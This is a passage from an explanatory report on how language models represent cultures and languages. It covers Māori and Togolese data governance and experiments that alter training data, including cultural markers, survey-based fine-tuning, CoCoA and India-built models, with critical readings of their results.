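Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose licence came up earlier, chose to keep control of its data. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku Media used the recordings to build a speech recognition system. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

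*IKTRACE* (2026) reports that companies offered to buy recordings from Te Hiku, which refused. *Power to the People* (2022) explains that Te Hiku refused because if outsiders owned the data, people with no connection to the language would build its tools and so shape its future. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that contributors keep ownership of their recordings and that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination. It also quotes a Māori view that information about a family or tribe belongs to the group, so one person's consent may not be enough to share it.

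The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) generalize this position. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, Indigenous communities should share fairly in any value that others create from their data. The Alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It argues that rules designed to increase sharing ignore power differences and their history. Aya's open licence fits the FAIR principles well, but it gives no community the authority to refuse a particular use.

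*It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes a tension between keeping control of a language's data and gaining technology that could help revive it. If a community withholds its recordings, general chatbots may go on handling its language badly, and outsiders may still build tools with material they find elsewhere. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that generative AI could help revive Indigenous languages, but that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organization release a speech model that used Māori. Te Hiku's own system shows that a community can refuse to sell its data and still have the technology, if it can raise the money and find the engineers.

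### Togo's appeal to its citizens

Some governments now organize the collection themselves. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reported in October that Togo had asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to develop AI models that reflect its many languages. Recordings could bring in people who speak a language but don't write it, if the campaign can reach those who are offline. An appeal for volunteers could also repeat Aya's pattern, with thousands of items in one language and a handful in another, unless the organizers set a target for each language.

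The AI for Developing Countries Forum, which Barker quotes, calls the project a model for how countries can assert their "cultural sovereignty". But state control of data is different from control by each language's speakers. If the government held all the recordings, speakers of a small Togolese language might have no more say over their use than if a foreign company held them. Under the CARE principles, those speakers would help decide who may use the recordings and would share in the benefits.

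## Experiments that change the training data

A collection campaign like Togo's will improve a language model only if training on the new data changes what the model does. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice and changing only the data. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the data, because the models also differ in size, design and post-training. Pretraining is expensive, so most training experiments change only the post-training data.

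### Cultural content from stage to stage

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) first looked for cultural content in public training datasets. They used Command A, a model made by their employer, Cohere, to tag 5.6 million samples by topic, task, the place each concerned and the role culture played in it. Under their rules, a question about a festival and a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean are both cultural, but an equation is not.

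| Dataset | Contents | Tagged as cultural (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Requests with example answers | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Requests with rated answers | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8 |
| Aya | Requests written by volunteers | 68.0 |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI | 23.9 |

The researchers call the decline in cultural content after pretraining a "culture funnel". They describe a fall at every stage, but their figures show more cultural content in UltraFeedback than in Dolci, which developers use earlier. All three standard post-training sets (Dolci, UltraFeedback and OpenThoughts) still have much less cultural content than the web text, and less than the questions people ask chatbots.

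Differences in subject matter explain part of the decline. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and less than 0.1% of those from CulturaX. But the cultural share also falls within subjects, from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts. By a rough calculation, if Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects and kept its own cultural share within each, its overall cultural share would be about 26%, still far below CulturaX's 65%.

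The method probably exaggerates the remaining gap. Command A processed whole web pages but only the requests in post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request. The cultural tags are also unreliable. Their agreement with the majority of three human annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators often disagreed with one another as well. Errors of this size could explain the difference between 12% and 18%, but are unlikely to explain the one between 65% and 0.8%.

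Sahu and colleagues added each dataset's languages one at a time, starting with English, to see what multilingual data contributes. The number of places kept rising, while the cultural share levelled off. The places were unevenly distributed within languages. Of the Spanish cultural samples in CulturaX that concerned an identifiable place, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people. India was the most common place overall, probably in part because the researchers took about 10,000 documents from each language other than English, and India has many languages.

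### Marking the samples

The researchers next tested whether a model would learn more from the same samples if they labelled the cultural content. They added no cultural text and only attached the tags, which they call markers. For the request "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea", the markers are:

| Marker | Value |
|---|---|
| Topic | Unspecified |
| Task | Writing and communication |
| Culture | Culture as dynamics (how people behave in a particular situation) |
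| Place | Korea |

In training, the markers came after the request and again before the answer. The researchers removed them from half of the requests, so the model also had to practise inferring them.

They trained Tiny Aya Base, a small multilingual model, once on 3.1 million samples with markers and once on the same samples without them. The model has 3.35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In a separate experiment, they further trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished version of the model, on only the 474,800 samples tagged as cultural, without markers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests.

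| Test | What it measures | Base, no markers | Base, markers | Global | Global, extra cultural training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| BBQ | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| BLEnD | Knowledge of everyday life in 16 regions | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
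| Global MMLU (short version) | Exam questions | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 51.9 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |

Cohere Labs' plain-language summary, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), gives the gains from markers as 8% on NormAd, 6% on BBQ and 2.3% on Global MMLU. These figures are percentage points; the relative gains were 12% on NormAd and 15% on BBQ.

Some of the gains are better evidence about culture than others. Global MMLU mostly tests school and university subjects. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so guessing would score 33%, and the model trained without markers did little better. On BLEnD, the markers lowered the score by a point. A marker can identify a sample as being about Ethiopia, but it can't add facts about Ethiopia that the dataset lacks. When BLEnD's questions were in local languages, the model with markers answered 60%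 correctly for the United States and 6% for the Indian state of Assam.

The gain on NormAd also depends on how the researchers ran the test. They tried four versions, and the 8-point gain comes from only one of them.

| Version of NormAd | Change from markers (points) | Change from extra cultural training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, immediate answer | +8.0 | +0.2 |
| English, immediate answer | +2.8 | +3.4 |
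| Several languages, reasoning first | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| English, reasoning first | −3.7 | +1.2 |

Markers lowered the score whenever the model reasoned before answering, as many current models do. The extra cultural training raised it slightly in all four versions, though it lowered the mathematics score by five points. The two methods also started from different models, and the unfinished model had more room to improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show that markers work better than more cultural data. The extra training also reused samples from the same dataset, much of which the researchers had translated from English, so the experiment didn't test new cultural data.

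Comparing the versions with and without markers isolates the effect of all the markers together, but not of the cultural ones alone, because the markers also gave the topic and the task. The researchers report only one run of each version, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

Sahu and colleagues also used examples from two of the tests to teach Command A the cultural categories, taking those for "dynamics" from NormAd and those for "bias" from BBQ. The markers may therefore have taught the model to recognize the kinds of question in these tests, even if it never saw a test question in training. None of the examples came from BLEnD, the only cultural test on which the markers lowered the main score.

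### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers can also fine-tune a model on answers from people it represents badly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* by fine-tuning Bielik 11B, from a Polish consortium, and Qwen3 4B, from Alibaba. They also tested Google's Gemma 3 12B without fine-tuning it.

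Each of the 63 personas combined a country, sex, age group and level of education, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each persona matched at least ten real respondents in the World Values Survey. The countries were the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the survey round used had no Polish data. The only question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10, and each model answered it 100 times as each persona.

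The researchers compared the answers with the survey using the Wasserstein distance, divided by nine so that it runs from 0 to 1:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F<sub>people</sub>(k) − F<sub>model</sub>(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, and the sum is the average number of steps the answers have to move.

Suppose 60% of group A answer 10 and 40% answer 1, everyone in group B answers 2, and a model always answers 5. For group A, 60% of the answers must move five steps and 40% must move four, an average of 4.6, so the distance is 4.6/9, or 0.51. For group B it is 3/9, or 0.33. If training raises the model's answer to 7 for everyone, the distance falls to 0.47 for group A but rises to 0.56 for group B.

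The average distances before fine-tuning were:

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to respondents from its own country, and Qwen was furthest from the Chinese respondents. However, the comparison between countries is uneven because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can more easily match the Chinese answers, just over half of which were 1, than the widely spread American ones.

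For each model, the researchers then chose the five personas that most reliably matched people's answers poorly. All five were American for Bielik and Chinese for Qwen. They fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003, each pairing a persona and a survey question with that group's most common answer. They left out all questions about religion so that the models couldn't memorize the answers to the test. The next table shows the change in distance, with a minus sign where a model moved closer to people's answers.

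| Personas | Bielik | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The five targeted | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| American, not targeted | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Chinese, not targeted | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets but got worse on 20 of the 23 Chinese personas. The 50% figure looks large partly because Bielik had started close to the Chinese answers. Its average distance from them rose to 0.25, about the same as its earlier distance from the Slovak personas. Still, the average distance over all 63 personas rose slightly, and the five worst-matched groups were now older Chinese people instead of Americans.

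Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement on an unseen question as a sign that Bielik had learned patterns in how these Americans answer surveys. Their other explanation, that the fine-tuning raised Bielik's answers for everyone, fits the results better. That would move its answers closer to those of the Americans and Slovaks, who average 6.7 and 6.4, and further from those of the Chinese, who average 2.8. Only six of the 12 other American personas improved, which would be surprising if Bielik had learned something general about Americans. Fine-tuning Bielik on the same number of examples from randomly chosen personas would help distinguish between the two explanations.

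Qwen's failure is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that its post-training discourages low answers about God, or that the model is too small, but they tested neither idea. For both models, the training examples also contained only each group's most common answer, while the test compared the whole spread of answers. In the American man's example, 37% of the real respondents answered 10, so a model that always answered 10 would misrepresent the other 63%.

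### Teaching a model when a preference fits

A change that helps in one context can do harm in another, and *CoCoA* tries to prevent this during training. Lee and colleagues corrected the bias scores for how common each word is, then used the corrected scores to train four models. In one of their examples, a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink should make sikhye, a sweet rice drink, more probable than espresso, while a sentence about drinking something alone at home should favour neither.

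Each training step uses the same pair of items in sentences with a cultural cue and in neutral sentences without one. One part of the training objective rewards the model for scoring the local item above the Western one when the cue is present. Another penalizes the squared difference between the two scores in neutral sentences, so the model can't satisfy both parts by making sikhye more probable everywhere. A third part limits how far the difference in neutral sentences moves from its original value.

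The table shows how often the Western item scored higher, averaged over Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic. The researchers' targets were 0% with a cue and 50% without one.

| Model | With a cue, before | With a cue, after | Neutral, before | Neutral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.1 | 17.7 | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 31.7 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
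| Mistral 7B | 42.6 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 53.2 |

Across all ten languages, the average with a cue fell from 43 to 24, and the average for neutral sentences ended at 50.2. Llama's score fell by less than half a point on each of five general tests.

The researchers also trained Llama with parts of the objective switched off to see what each part contributes. Without the penalty for neutral sentences, the neutral score was 37.0 instead of 53.2, so the model favoured local items even when nothing in the sentence called for them. BiasEdit, an existing method for removing stereotypes, had a similar effect in Korean. It lowered Llama's score from 47.0 to 20.8 in sentences with a cue, but also from 49.4 to 21.8 in neutral ones. As with Bielik, much of the apparent improvement was a general shift that occurred with or without a cue.

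The test sentences and items didn't appear in training, but they came from the same two benchmarks and had the same fill-in-the-blank form. The results therefore don't show that the models would write a different story or email. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate version for each language and didn't test whether training on Korean affects preferences about Vietnam, a risk worth checking given Bielik's results.

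### Models made for India

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models built for India represent Indians better than general models do, as they should if text in local languages were enough. It compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o.

Some of the Indian models are fine-tuned versions of global models, which allows a comparison before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CulturalBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about customs.

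| Original and Indian version | India, before | India, after | United States, before | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Gajendra | 57 | 45 | 69 | 59 |
| Llama 2 7B, Airavata | 57 | 52 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemma 7B, Aryabhatta | 50 | 53 | 82 | 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, Sarvam-M | 81 | 79 | 92 | 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India after fine-tuning. The gap in results between the two countries may exist because the 46 questions about India are harder than the 20 about the United States. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem. Three of the four models also got worse on the American questions, so the fine-tuning probably made them forget facts in general rather than making them more Western.

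The models' opinions were no closer to home. The researchers chose 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ and calculated

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the United States) / (1 − similarity between the two countries)

Tilt ranges from −1, the furthest a model can lean towards the United States, to 1, the furthest it can lean towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, and no Indian model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English without a country named. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans chose "somewhat good" or "very good". Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Its answer was closer to Americans' answers than to Indians', but much more uniform than either.

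On the ten-question map of values, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was under the default prompt. Naming India in the prompt hardly moved them. With some prompts, Sarvam-M came closer to India than the United States did, but the Mistral model it was built from came closer still. The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or exoticized Indian culture.

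Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially in pretraining. On this account, the origin of a text matters more than its language. A model trained on a Hindi translation of American advice on writing to a boss learns the Hindi wording, but not how Indians write to their bosses. Fine-tuning can then improve a model's Hindi while its assumptions about offices and weddings still come from the pretraining text.

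This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that adding languages doesn't raise the cultural share of a dataset. But the study didn't vary the pretraining data, and each company made many of its own choices about data and training. A direct test would pretrain two identical models on equal amounts of Hindi, one on text by Indian authors and the other on translations from English.

*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trained 33 models from scratch on news articles, some from one continent and others from around the world. Half of the settings added each article's web address, country and continent to the training data. Because the models were otherwise alike, the study could attribute differences in behaviour to this metadata. It also tested the models with and without metadata in the question, which separates the effect of metadata in training from its effect in the question.

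Training from scratch is affordable mainly for small models, and one of *MAPLE*'s two sizes has only 500 million parameters. The largest model trained in the marker, survey and *CoCoA* experiments had only 12 billion. The results may not carry over to the much larger models behind leading chatbots. A large model may have retained enough about Assam for a marker or a little fine-tuning to bring it out, while a small one has retained almost nothing. Markers would be among the cheapest of these methods to try on a larger model, because they require no new text.
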